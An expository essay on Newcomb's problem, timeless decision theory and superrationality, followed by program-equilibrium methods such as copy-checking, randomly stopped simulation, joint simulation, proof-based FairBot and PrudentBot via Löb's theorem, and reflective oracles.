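If Newcomb's problem is meaningful, the remaining regress is computational. The predictor can have a complete, finite description of the situation and still not know whether to write "one" or "two", since both are consistent with it. If he tries to find out by simulating everyone in the description, he has to simulate a predictor who has the same description and a blank slip of paper.

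## The argument from identical algorithms

A chooser in an endless chain of simulations cannot find out what happens at the next level by running it. She may still know how the choice there relates to her own. If the next chooser is her exact copy, with exactly the same information, the two of them cannot choose differently. Timeless decision theory starts from this fact. In Newcomb's problem, the argument is:

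1. Every chooser in the chain runs the same deterministic algorithm.
2. Every chooser has the same input.
3. So if any of them reaches a choice, they all reach the same one.
4. Each chooser may therefore evaluate an option as if everyone in the chain took it.
5. If everyone takes one box, each gets $1,000,000. If everyone takes both, each gets $1,000. No other outcome is left.
6. So take one box.

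For two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Hofstadter's payoffs, it becomes:

1. Both players run the same deterministic algorithm.
2. Both players have the same input.
3. So if either reaches a choice, both reach the same one.
4. Each player may therefore evaluate an option as if both took it.
5. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. No other outcome is left.
6. So cooperate.

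Some critics deny that a real chooser and a simulated one can have the same input, and causal decision theorists reject step 4 even for perfect copies.

### Why copies choose alike

Step 3 follows from the first two. A deterministic algorithm and its input fix the first state of a run, and each state fixes the next. Two runs that start in the same state therefore go through the same states in the same order. If one stops after a million steps with the answer "one box", so does the other.

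Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a *computation*, which is an algorithm with all its inputs filled in. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm. If you set X to 987 and enter 678, you get the computation 678 × 987, which has only one result. Steps 1 and 2 together mean every level performs the same computation.

The chain can be endless without spoiling this. A simulation has to work upwards from the last level, and an endless chain has no last level. Step 3 needs no starting point, because it compares any two levels directly. Adding it to the rule for the boxes gives:

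```
the box at level n is full  if and only if  c(n+1) = "one box"
c(n+1) = c(n)
so the box at level n is full  if and only if  c(n) = "one box"
```

Two outcomes in the payoff table are now impossible. You can't get $1,001,000, because you would have to take both boxes while your copy takes one, and you can't get $0, because you would have to take one box while your copy takes both. The dominance argument relies on both outcomes for its comparisons.

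The six steps apply to a chain of two levels just as they do to an infinite one. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which needs only one simulation, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy him and his surroundings at 7 am, run the copy, and fill the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 am. Both Andys hear the same recording, which says that the experimenters have already filled the box or left it empty. This is true for the original and false for the copy, but their inputs match, so neither can tell which he is.

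In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' inputs might differ trivially, for example if the instructions call one player Mary and the other Norman. Yudkowsky suggests that "What should Mary do to get the best result for Mary?" and the same question about Norman are in a sense one computation, since both become "What should I do to get the best result for me?"

### Hofstadter's superrational players

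Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 without mentioning simulations. He thought that if a problem has a correct answer that reasoning can find, everyone who reasons well enough will find it. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same problem, so the correct answer must be the same for both. A superrational player knows this before she knows the answer, so she compares only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing and picks the best.

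His definition is circular, because it defines a superrational player as one who takes into account that the others are superrational too. But it also includes a procedure that one can follow, unlike the empty definition of "rational" that Maitzen and Wilson discussed with their referee.

To test for a Nash equilibrium, you change one player's choice and hold the others fixed. Mutual cooperation fails this test because either player could raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. A superrational player instead changes all the choices together, so she never considers the outcome in which she alone defects and gets 5. In Hofstadter's view, both players reach the same choice by the same reasoning, and she doesn't believe that her cooperation *causes* the other player to cooperate. Against an ordinary game theorist she defects, since she has no reason to expect their choices to match.

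Hofstadter also described a game that nobody wins if all the players make the same choice. An eccentric trillionaire writes to 20 people and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If all 20 follow the same deterministic rule, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does, so nobody wins. Superrational players should instead each roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on, say, 1. Exactly one telegram then arrives with probability 20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%.

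These players have the same strategy but can choose differently. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post objected that a strategy can be a set of probabilities, so proving that two players have the same strategy doesn't prove that they will behave alike. Step 1 therefore requires a deterministic algorithm. Random numbers count as input, so two players who roll their own dice have different inputs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, choosing at random wouldn't help the players. Suppose both cooperate with probability c, independently of each other. Each player's expected payoff is then 3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)², which simplifies to 1 + 3c − c². This rises from 1 when c is 0 to 3 when c is 1, so the best shared strategy is to cooperate with certainty.

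### How symmetry cuts the regress short

Yudkowsky's 2009 post put this reasoning to work on the regress of conditions, in which I cooperate only if you would cooperate if and only if I did, and you impose the same condition on me. He did not try to work through the conditions. Each player can instead expect the other to be reasoning symmetrically about a symmetrical problem, and so to reach the symmetrical conclusion. If a is my choice and b is yours, the whole stack of conditions gives way to one equation:

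```
b = a
```

Your choice now depends on mine in a known way, so I can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose to cooperate.

One reader objected that if such reasoning from symmetry is allowed, nobody needs timeless decision theory to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply in the comments was that the theory lets you use anything you can prove, including that two computations have the same output because they have the same overall structure, even if that structure contains regresses you haven't resolved. Causal decision theory doesn't let you use such a proof in your decision, so you need a theory that does.

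Two long programs can illustrate the first half of this reply. You can compare their texts character by character, and if the texts and inputs are the same, you know the programs will not return different answers, even if you have no idea what either does.

A causal decision theorist can prove that her copy will choose as she does. But when she works out what would happen if she cooperated, she holds the copy's choice fixed, so the proof makes no difference to her decision. Symmetry therefore can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without a rule for evaluating options that lets the copy's choice vary with one's own.

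### The procedure of timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky takes this rule from the theory of *causal networks*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed. A causal network is a diagram in which each node stands for something that can vary, and arrows run from causes to effects. To work out what would happen if you changed something, you *intervene* on its node, which means setting it to the value you want, cutting the arrows that lead into it, and recalculating everything downstream. For example, if you wet a pavement with a hose, you can work out how slippery it will be, but you shouldn't conclude that it has rained.

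Causal decision theory intervenes on the agent's physical act, while timeless decision theory adds a node to the causal network and intervenes on that. To show why the node is needed, Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the sum. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you might give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each calculator. If the two displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, and a ticket that paid $100 in that case would be worth $25. But the ticket is nearly worthless, because both calculators are doing the same multiplication and should show the same answer.

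You already know everything about the machines, but that knowledge doesn't explain why their displays must match. You don't know the answer to the sum, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about the answer, not a physical effect of the number 669,186 on the calculators. It behaves like a common cause because learning the answer would tell you what both displays show.

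An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know the output of her own computation either. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, sets out what a timeless agent does with this fact. In outline, she follows these steps:

1. Draw the causal network for the situation.
2. Add a node for the unknown output of the computation that she is now running.
3. Draw an arrow from this node to every place where the same computation runs.
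4. For each option, set the node to that option, cut any arrows into it, and recalculate everything downstream.
5. Work out the expected utility of each option and return the option with the highest.

For a chooser with one simulated copy, the network looks like this:

```
            output of the computation
               /                \
   simulated choice          real choice
              |                  |
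        opaque box               |
               \                /
                    payoff
```

If she sets the top node to "one box", both copies take one box, the opaque box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", the opaque box is empty and the payoff is $1,000. A causal decision theorist cuts the graph lower down, just above "real choice". The opaque box is not downstream of that cut, so in her calculation the probability that it is full doesn't depend on what she does.

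As a formula, the rule is to choose the option A that maximises

```
the sum, over all outcomes O, of
    U(O) × P(O would result if this computation returned A)
```

where U(O) is the utility of outcome O. This is a plain-language form of the formula that Yudkowsky (2009) gives in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. The words "this computation" refer to the calculation that the formula itself describes. Such self-reference is harmless, since a program can contain its own text, as Kleene's theorem guarantees.

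The predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy of the agent's computation. If the predictor's method is only 99% reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and assigns it that probability. The expected values are then the same as in evidential decision theory.

Altair also covers a player who isn't sure what algorithm her opponent runs. The network has one node for timeless decision theory and another for whatever else the opponent might run. Suppose the opponent is a timeless agent in the same situation with probability t, and otherwise always defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is worth 3t and defecting is worth 1, so the player should cooperate if t is above 1/3. If the other possible opponents always cooperate instead, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4t, so t has to be above 1/2. When t is zero, she defects either way. The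 theory therefore recommends cooperating only with players whose choices are likely enough to depend on the same computation.

Recalculating "everything downstream" includes recalculating facts that the agent has already observed. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying of thirst in a desert when a driver stops. He is very good at reading faces, and he will take her to town only if he expects her to give him $100 on arrival. If she follows causal or evidential decision theory, she would keep the money once in town, so the driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. If she follows timeless decision theory, she still works out, after reaching town, what would follow if her computation returned "don't pay". The driver's forecast is downstream of that output, so she pays because she calculates that otherwise she would never have left the desert.

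The procedure isn't yet a complete algorithm. Yudkowsky postponed the full formal version in his 2010 paper, and his advice was to "ask a human mathematician" what probabilities to give the possible results of an unfinished calculation. Altair adds that nobody has a mechanical method for deciding where the extra nodes belong. These gaps do little harm in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, because the setup specifies where the computation runs. They would matter to an agent who had to discover for herself which other minds were running her computation.

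### Why the agent does not have to predict herself

An agent who asks what will happen if she takes one box seems to need a prediction of her own choice, since the predictor's action depends on it. If she gets this prediction by running her own algorithm, she is back in the loop:

```
decide():
    mine = decide()                # what will I choose?
    box  = fill(mine)
    return best_option(box)
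```

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* offers a way out. Yudkowsky wrote it in reply to Gary Drescher, who had proposed a theory in which an agent also chooses which facts to ignore when imagining her options. Drescher had shown why she must ignore some of them. Suppose she has seven options, A1 to A7, worth 1 to 7 respectively. She works out that A7 is worth 7 and then considers A6. She reasons, "If I chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best option." But A6 is worth 6, so she has contradicted herself.

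Each step of her reasoning would be sound if she had seen an agent of this kind choose A6, because she could then infer that A6 was at least as good as A7. Her mistake is to draw the same inference from a choice she is only imagining. An intervention prevents this by cutting the arrows into the output node. She can still reason forwards from "my computation returns A6" to its effects, but not backwards to the reasons that would have produced it.

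Yudkowsky suggests that the same cut may be needed to stop an infinite regress, in which the formula has to model its own output in order to decide its own output. With the cut in place, the program becomes:

```
decide():
    for each option:
        output = option            # set the output, don't compute it
        value[option] = expected utility of everything downstream
    return the option with the highest value
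```

The procedure no longer calls `decide`. Instead, the agent takes each possible output in turn and uses the network to work out its consequences, including what her copies do. With two options, she finishes after two evaluations.

Causal decision theory, the rival of timeless decision theory, also sets the agent's act instead of predicting it. It therefore avoids the loop in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where it recommends two-boxing whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. That probability matters in Yudkowsky's variant, which adds the option of taking both boxes and also betting $100 that the opaque box is full, at odds that return $500 if it is. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent who relies on this record expects to gain 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 from the bet. She takes it and loses $100, because the predictor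 foresaw that she would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know what she will choose before she chooses it.

A timeless agent evaluates the third option the same way as the others. If her computation returns "both boxes and the bet", the opaque box is empty and she leaves with $900. She doesn't need a separate forecast of herself. The regress is therefore a reason both to intervene and to do so on the shared output, though a causal decision theorist may still think that asking what follows from each output is the wrong way to evaluate one's options.

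### Equal outputs and a definite output

Step 3 is weaker than it looks. It establishes that the levels don't disagree, but not what they agree on:

| Algorithm at every level | Output at every level |
|---|---|
| Always take one box | one box |
| Causal decision theory | both boxes |
| Timeless decision theory | one box |
| Run the next level and copy its choice | none, because the run never ends |

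All four chains satisfy steps 1 to 3. Two causal decision theorists can be perfect copies, know it, and each take both boxes. In terms of fixed points, the equations c₀ = c₁ = c₂ = … have two solutions, one in which every agent takes one box and one in which every agent takes both. The equations give no reason to prefer either solution.

Step 3 also does not show that any agent reaches a choice. In the last row of the table, each level waits forever for the next one, so no level chooses differently from any other only because no level chooses at all. This limits the reply in the comments on the 2009 post. You can ignore a regress inside two matching computations if you just haven't worked out its result, but not if it never produces one, because then the computations have no output to share.

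Step 4 is meant to choose between the two solutions by comparing their payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000. The agents have to make this comparison themselves. If an onlooker correctly told a chain of causal decision theorists that they would all be richer if they all took one box, they would still take both. Step 4 therefore settles the output only if it is part of the algorithm that every level runs. The program for timeless decision theory above meets this condition, since it tries both outputs and returns the better one. This procedure makes its output definite, and the output would be the same if no copies of the agent existed, provided she still believed that they did.

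One objection is that this program compares a possible case with an impossible one. If a timeless agent's algorithm returns "one box", then "both boxes at every level" is as impossible as a wrong answer to 678 × 987. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that an agent may consider an impossible option if she doesn't know that it is impossible. Every agent who deliberates has to imagine options that she won't take, and for a deterministic agent all of these are logically impossible. She knows from the start that two runs of one computation can't return different results, so she shouldn't consider cases in which they do. Yudkowsky criticizes the causal decision theorist for considering such a case when he imagines taking one box while a perfect simulation of him takes both. The timeless agent doesn't yet know whether "one box at every level" or "both boxes at every level" is impossible, so she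 may consider both.

This defence depends on her not knowing her own output. Suppose that a mathematician shows her a proof that her algorithm returns "one box". She then knows that "both boxes at every level" is impossible too, and a rule against imagining known impossibilities would leave her with nothing to compare. Yudkowsky answers that she doesn't know her decision as a logical fact as long as she admits the slightest chance that further thought will change it. In the formal procedure, however, an intervention sets the output node to each option in turn, whatever she believes about its actual value, so she can compare the options even after seeing the proof.

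The comparison can also end in a tie. In Slezak's game with boxes X and Y, both consistent solutions pay nothing, because the money is always in the other box. The agent then needs another rule to choose between them. Any deterministic rule will work, and her copies will follow it too.

In Newcomb's problem the two solutions pay different amounts, so a timeless agent can choose after two short evaluations. But she can receive the $1,000,000 in step 5 only if the predictor has finished his work. If he insists on filling the simulated box before he runs the simulated chooser, he never runs her, however quickly she would have decided.

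## How a chain of simulations can be made to end

Agents that simulate one another can act on the result only if the simulations end. Computer scientists have found several ways to write programs that predict one another and still finish. The oldest works only between exact copies, but the later ones also work between programs that have little in common.

The usual setting for this work is a *program game*. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then makes a move. Each player wants to submit the program that will earn them the most. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

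### Reading the other program instead of running it

The simplest way to avoid an endless chain is not to simulate anyone. As Tennenholtz points out, a program is a set of instructions but also a file, and files can be compared:

```
copy_checker(other):
    if text of other == my own text: return "cooperate"
    else: return "defect"
```

`copy_checker` compares the other program's text with its own. This comparison ends after finitely many characters, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can contain its own text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who submit `copy_checker` get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against `copy_checker` faces a defector and gets at most 1.

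Programs of this kind can sustain many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result that describes all the payoffs that can arise in equilibrium. An equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could get by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least her *minimax* payoff, the most she can secure when everyone else tries to keep her payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1.

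Some of these outcomes are lopsided. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). One player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would always defect against any other program she submitted.

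This method works only if the programs match character for character, which is a stricter condition than the argument from identical algorithms requires. If one player types an extra space, or writes "if the texts differ, defect, else cooperate", the programs no longer match and both defect. Each program reads the other, so a player's choice of program affects what the other program does. Even a causal decision theorist therefore has a reason to submit `copy_checker`, so the method doesn't show that copies should cooperate *because* they are copies.

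### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to simulation and gave each program a small probability ε of stopping:

```
grounded(other):
    with probability ε: return "cooperate"
    otherwise:          return other(grounded)   # run the other program

# and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each real program starts a chain in which one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. The chain ends at each level with probability ε. If L is the average number of levels, counting the real one, then L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, because there is always one level, and with probability 1 − ε the chain continues for an average of L more. Therefore L = 1/ε. If ε is 1%, a chain has 100 levels on average, and the chance that it has more than 500 is about 0.7%. A chain can exceed any fixed number of levels, but the probability that it goes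 on forever is zero.

The last level cooperates without running a simulation, and every level above it copies the move of the level below. The real programs therefore cooperate no matter how long their chains are, and chance affects only how long they take. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit-for-Tat in a repeated game, where the last level corresponds to the cooperative first round and each level above it copies the round before.

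A player might try to exploit this program by always defecting. The program then cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects, so with Hofstadter's payoffs the defector expects

```
5ε + 1(1 − ε)  =  1 + 4ε
```

Mutual cooperation pays 3, so always defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose a player's program defects with probability q. The simulation of it defects with the same probability, but independently, because it uses different random numbers. The other program therefore cooperates with probability c = 1 − (1 − ε)q, and the defector expects

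```
3(1 − q)c + q(5c + 1 − c)  =  3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²
```

For small q the last term is negligible, so defecting raises a player's score if 3ε − 1 is positive. The program therefore deters every rate of defection only if ε is at most 1/3. If ε is 0.4, a player who always defects gets 2.6, but one who defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.02, slightly more than a cooperator. This is because a player who rarely defects usually does so against a cooperator, which gains 2, while a player who always defects mostly faces defection, where defecting gains only 1.

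These limits depend on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator and gives a limit of 2/3. The same calculation with those payoffs yields 3 + (3ε − 2)q, which gives the same limit. Defecting then gains 1 whatever the other player does, so occasional and constant defection have the same limit.

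Random stopping works even when the agents aren't identical, because the program copies the move of whatever program it faces. Two players can use different values of ε, and one of them can set ε to zero, since the chain still ends at a level run by the other. The argument from identical algorithms doesn't apply even to two exact copies of `grounded`, because their random numbers give them different inputs. They make the same move because every possible chain ends in cooperation.

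The method can be slow when ε is small. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thought it wasteful for two programs to call each other a hundred times before doing something anyone could have predicted. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the calls.

Filan also worried that the program cooperates with a program that *always* cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could get 5. Oesterheld replied that exploiting such a program may be risky if a strategic player submitted it, because that player may have picked it at random from a sequence of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. The second will therefore defect against a program that defects against the first.

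### A predictor that stops at random

The same trick works for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, whose program called itself before it ever ran the chooser:

```
predict():
    with probability ε: return "one box"
    box = fill(predict())
    return choose(rules, box)
```

The rules can state that, with probability ε, the predictor fills the opaque box without simulating anyone. This statement is true at every level of simulation, so the predictor can stop without misleading the simulated choosers. The chain then ends after 1/ε calls on average.

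A one-boxer always finds the million, while a two-boxer finds it only when the predictor stops before simulating anyone. The two-boxer's expected payoff is therefore $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000, or $11,000 if ε is 1%. One-boxing has the higher expected value as long as ε is below 0.999. The predictor can use this method with any chooser it can simulate accurately, whatever theory of choice she follows.

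### More than two players

With three players, random stopping can fail. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average exceeds one, so the tree of simulations can grow faster than its branches end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, make the chain end by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the count is 3. The program then simulates every program, including itself, first with one number removed from the start of the sequence, then with two, then with three. The simulated programs have counts of 2, 1 and 0. A program with a count of 0 moves without simulating anyone, so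 no branch goes deeper than three nested calls.

Each program can thus base its move on what everyone would have done in several earlier "rounds". This allows strategies that need a longer memory than Tit-for-Tat, such as punishing whoever defected first. The number of calls still grows so fast that the average running time is infinite for small ε, even though every run ends. The programs make the average finite by storing the result of each simulation instead of repeating it.

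Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where these programs share random numbers. The programs can then sustain any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than her minimax payoff. This is not true without shared random numbers, as they show with a game about three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 alone defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

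Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Each of the other two pirates then sees him defect in every simulated round or in none. They use separate random numbers, so each has a 3/4 chance of seeing it, but only 9/16 of the time do both see it and hire lawyers together. The defector's expected share is

```
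both hire lawyers:       9/16 × 9                           =  5.0625
not both hire lawyers:   7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10)       =  5.6875

total    10.75
```

This is more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, he still gets about 10.66. With shared random numbers, both would see the same simulated defection and could punish it together.

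Cooper and colleagues also consider a broader class of programs that use simulations in other ways. These can sustain more outcomes, but without shared random numbers they can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Nobody yet knows exactly which ones they can sustain. They can sustain all of them when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, because punishments then add up and the punishers don't need to coordinate.

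Even with two players, the longer memory helps. In one example, player 1 has $3 to keep or send. If he sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps $4 and returns $2 or keeps $2 and returns $4. Oesterheld's original program can't sustain an outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 chooses at random between the two splits. A program that uses only one simulated move can't distinguish a player who is greedy half the time from one who is always greedy. The newer programs can compare many simulated rounds, so they can sustain an outcome in which player 2 is greedy about half the time.

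The programs don't have to be identical, but they need more coordination than in the two-player version. Oesterheld told Filan that the close match with repeated games depends on everyone using the same ε and the same random numbers. If the players choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but their behaviour is harder to analyse.

### Watching one simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents who watch a single simulation together. Before two agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a device shows both of them a simulation of their game. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are real and that nobody will react to their moves.

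Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents a device too. To prevent an endless chain, the device has a small probability p of failing each time, say 1%:

```
history():
    with probability p: earlier = no simulations
    otherwise:          earlier = history()
    both agents see "earlier" and choose their moves
    return earlier, followed by these moves
```

Only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs, and all the agents care only about those payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues show that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which later rounds count for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and each level above it to the next round.

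Suppose the agents play with Hofstadter's payoffs, and both cooperate until they see a defection and always defect after that. If an agent instead defects after seeing only cooperation, there is a probability p that no level exists above, in which case the agent is real and gets 5. Otherwise every pair of agents above will see the defection and defect too, and the real payoff is 1. Defecting is therefore worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Cooperating is worth 3, so it is at least as good if p is at most 1/2. At a failure rate of p = 1%, defecting is worth 1.04.

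The folk theorems for repeated games apply here too, including their unpleasant implications. Kovarik and colleagues describe an agent who demands to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and who threatens to defect permanently if the other refuses.

The chance of failure also leaves agents a reason to cooperate, which a fixed limit on simulations would not. Suppose the agents know that the device always runs exactly 100 nested simulations. Agents who have seen 100 know they are real, so they defect. Those who have seen 99 know that the real agents will defect regardless, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down to agents who have seen none. Kovarik and colleagues show more generally that a limited budget of simulations makes the game equivalent to a finitely repeated one.

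The two agents don't have to be alike. Each cooperates because the other may see a defection and punish it. A superrational player, by contrast, cooperates because she expects the other player's choice to match her own. Kovarik and colleagues note that cooperation in their game doesn't depend on whether one-boxing or two-boxing is correct in Newcomb's problem.

### Proof instead of simulation

Two programs can also predict each other by proving things about each other. *FairBot* cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it:

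```
fairbot(other):
    if there is a proof that other(fairbot) = "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    else: return "defect"
```

The program originated in unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev and later appeared in print in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014). Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express facts about both.

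Two FairBots look as if they should get stuck like the two imitators. To prove that the second cooperates, it seems one must first prove that the first does, which depends on the second again. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a proof exists anyway. For any statement P:

```
If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true",
then Peano arithmetic proves P.
```

The condition is a real restriction, because Peano arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though we expect this to be so. If it could, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and since it also proves that 0 is not 1, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. This would prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed it can't do unless its axioms are inconsistent.

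The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that states "if S is provable, then P". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can contain its own text.

1. If S is provable, then Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then P". It can also check the proof of S, so it proves "S is provable". Together these prove P.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
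3. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together with step 2, this proves "if S is provable, then P".
4. But that is what S states, so Peano arithmetic has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove "S is provable", and with step 3 it proves P.

Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, then each FairBot has a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, "if P is provable, then P", from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves P, and both FairBots cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot then defects, and that player gets 1 instead of 3.

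Löb's theorem gives the programs a definite output, but which fixed point they reach depends on what their programmer has them try to prove. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, the argument treats "cooperate" and "defect" as mere labels. So two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Filan compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

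### Limited searches and unlike programs

No one can run FairBot as described above. No general method can tell whether a proof exists, so when there is none, FairBot will search forever and never defect. The mathematician Andrew Critch dealt with this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His version of FairBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, such as a million characters, and defects if it finds none.

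Löb's theorem doesn't automatically hold after this change. In step 1 above, Peano arithmetic proves that it has a proof of S. This new proof has a length too, so one statement in the argument can be provable within the limit when the next isn't. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. It shows that two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Barasz and colleagues also study a wider family of proof-based programs, and in 2021 they added a note that bounded versions of their results still had to be proved.

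Two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs, because the argument used only the fact that each cooperates if it can prove that the other does. Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Against a copy of itself, both halves of this sentence describe the same output, so the proof is immediate and doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC is the closest of these programs to the argument from identical algorithms, because it acts on a proven link between the two outputs without first working out what either will be. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) accordingly classes CIMCIC and the copy-checkers as similarity-based, but not FairBot or Oesterheld's `grounded`.

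The clearest evidence that cooperation doesn't require similar programs is that `grounded` and FairBot cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves this as follows:

1. If it is provable that `grounded` cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, `grounded` cooperates, either outright or by copying.
3. So if it is provable that `grounded` cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that `grounded` cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates, and so does `grounded`.

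These two programs use different algorithms and different methods of prediction. One uses random numbers and runs its opponent, while the other searches for proofs and never runs another program.

Oesterheld's note extends this to CIMCIC and to *PrudentBot*, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot can't rule out that FairBot will find a bogus proof that a constant defector cooperates. To cooperate with `grounded`, PrudentBot must also accept a proof that the other program *probably* defects against a constant defector, since `grounded` has a probability ε of cooperating with any opponent.

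| Program | Its exact copy | Its copy with an extra space | FairBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | cooperates | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| Random stopping | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects with probability 1 − ε |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

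Unlike simulation, proof needs no random numbers, and the computation it requires doesn't grow as ε shrinks. But one can often run a program without being able to prove anything useful about it. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation for this reason, and give large neural networks as an example.

### Oracles that may answer at random

None of these methods gives an answer for the contrarian, the program that does the opposite of whatever its own simulation does. It has no fixed point if it must either cooperate or defect for certain, but it has one if it can choose at random. A *reflective oracle* uses this fact. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program cooperates greater than t?", even when the program can consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than t and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may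 answer at random, with any probability of yes.

Suppose the contrarian asks the oracle whether its own probability of cooperating is greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer will always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the contrarian cooperates with probability exactly 1/2. That is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so its answers are consistent.

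The same idea works for all programs at once. Suppose a list gives the probability of a "yes" for every possible question. The list determines the behaviour of every program that consults the oracle, and that behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a list that is correct about the behaviour it produces. If every answer had to be a definite yes or no, such a list might not exist, as the contrarian shows. If the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its extension to infinitely many dimensions guarantee that one exists. For programs that might never halt, the oracle may treat unfinished runs as if they ended in cooperation some fraction of the time.

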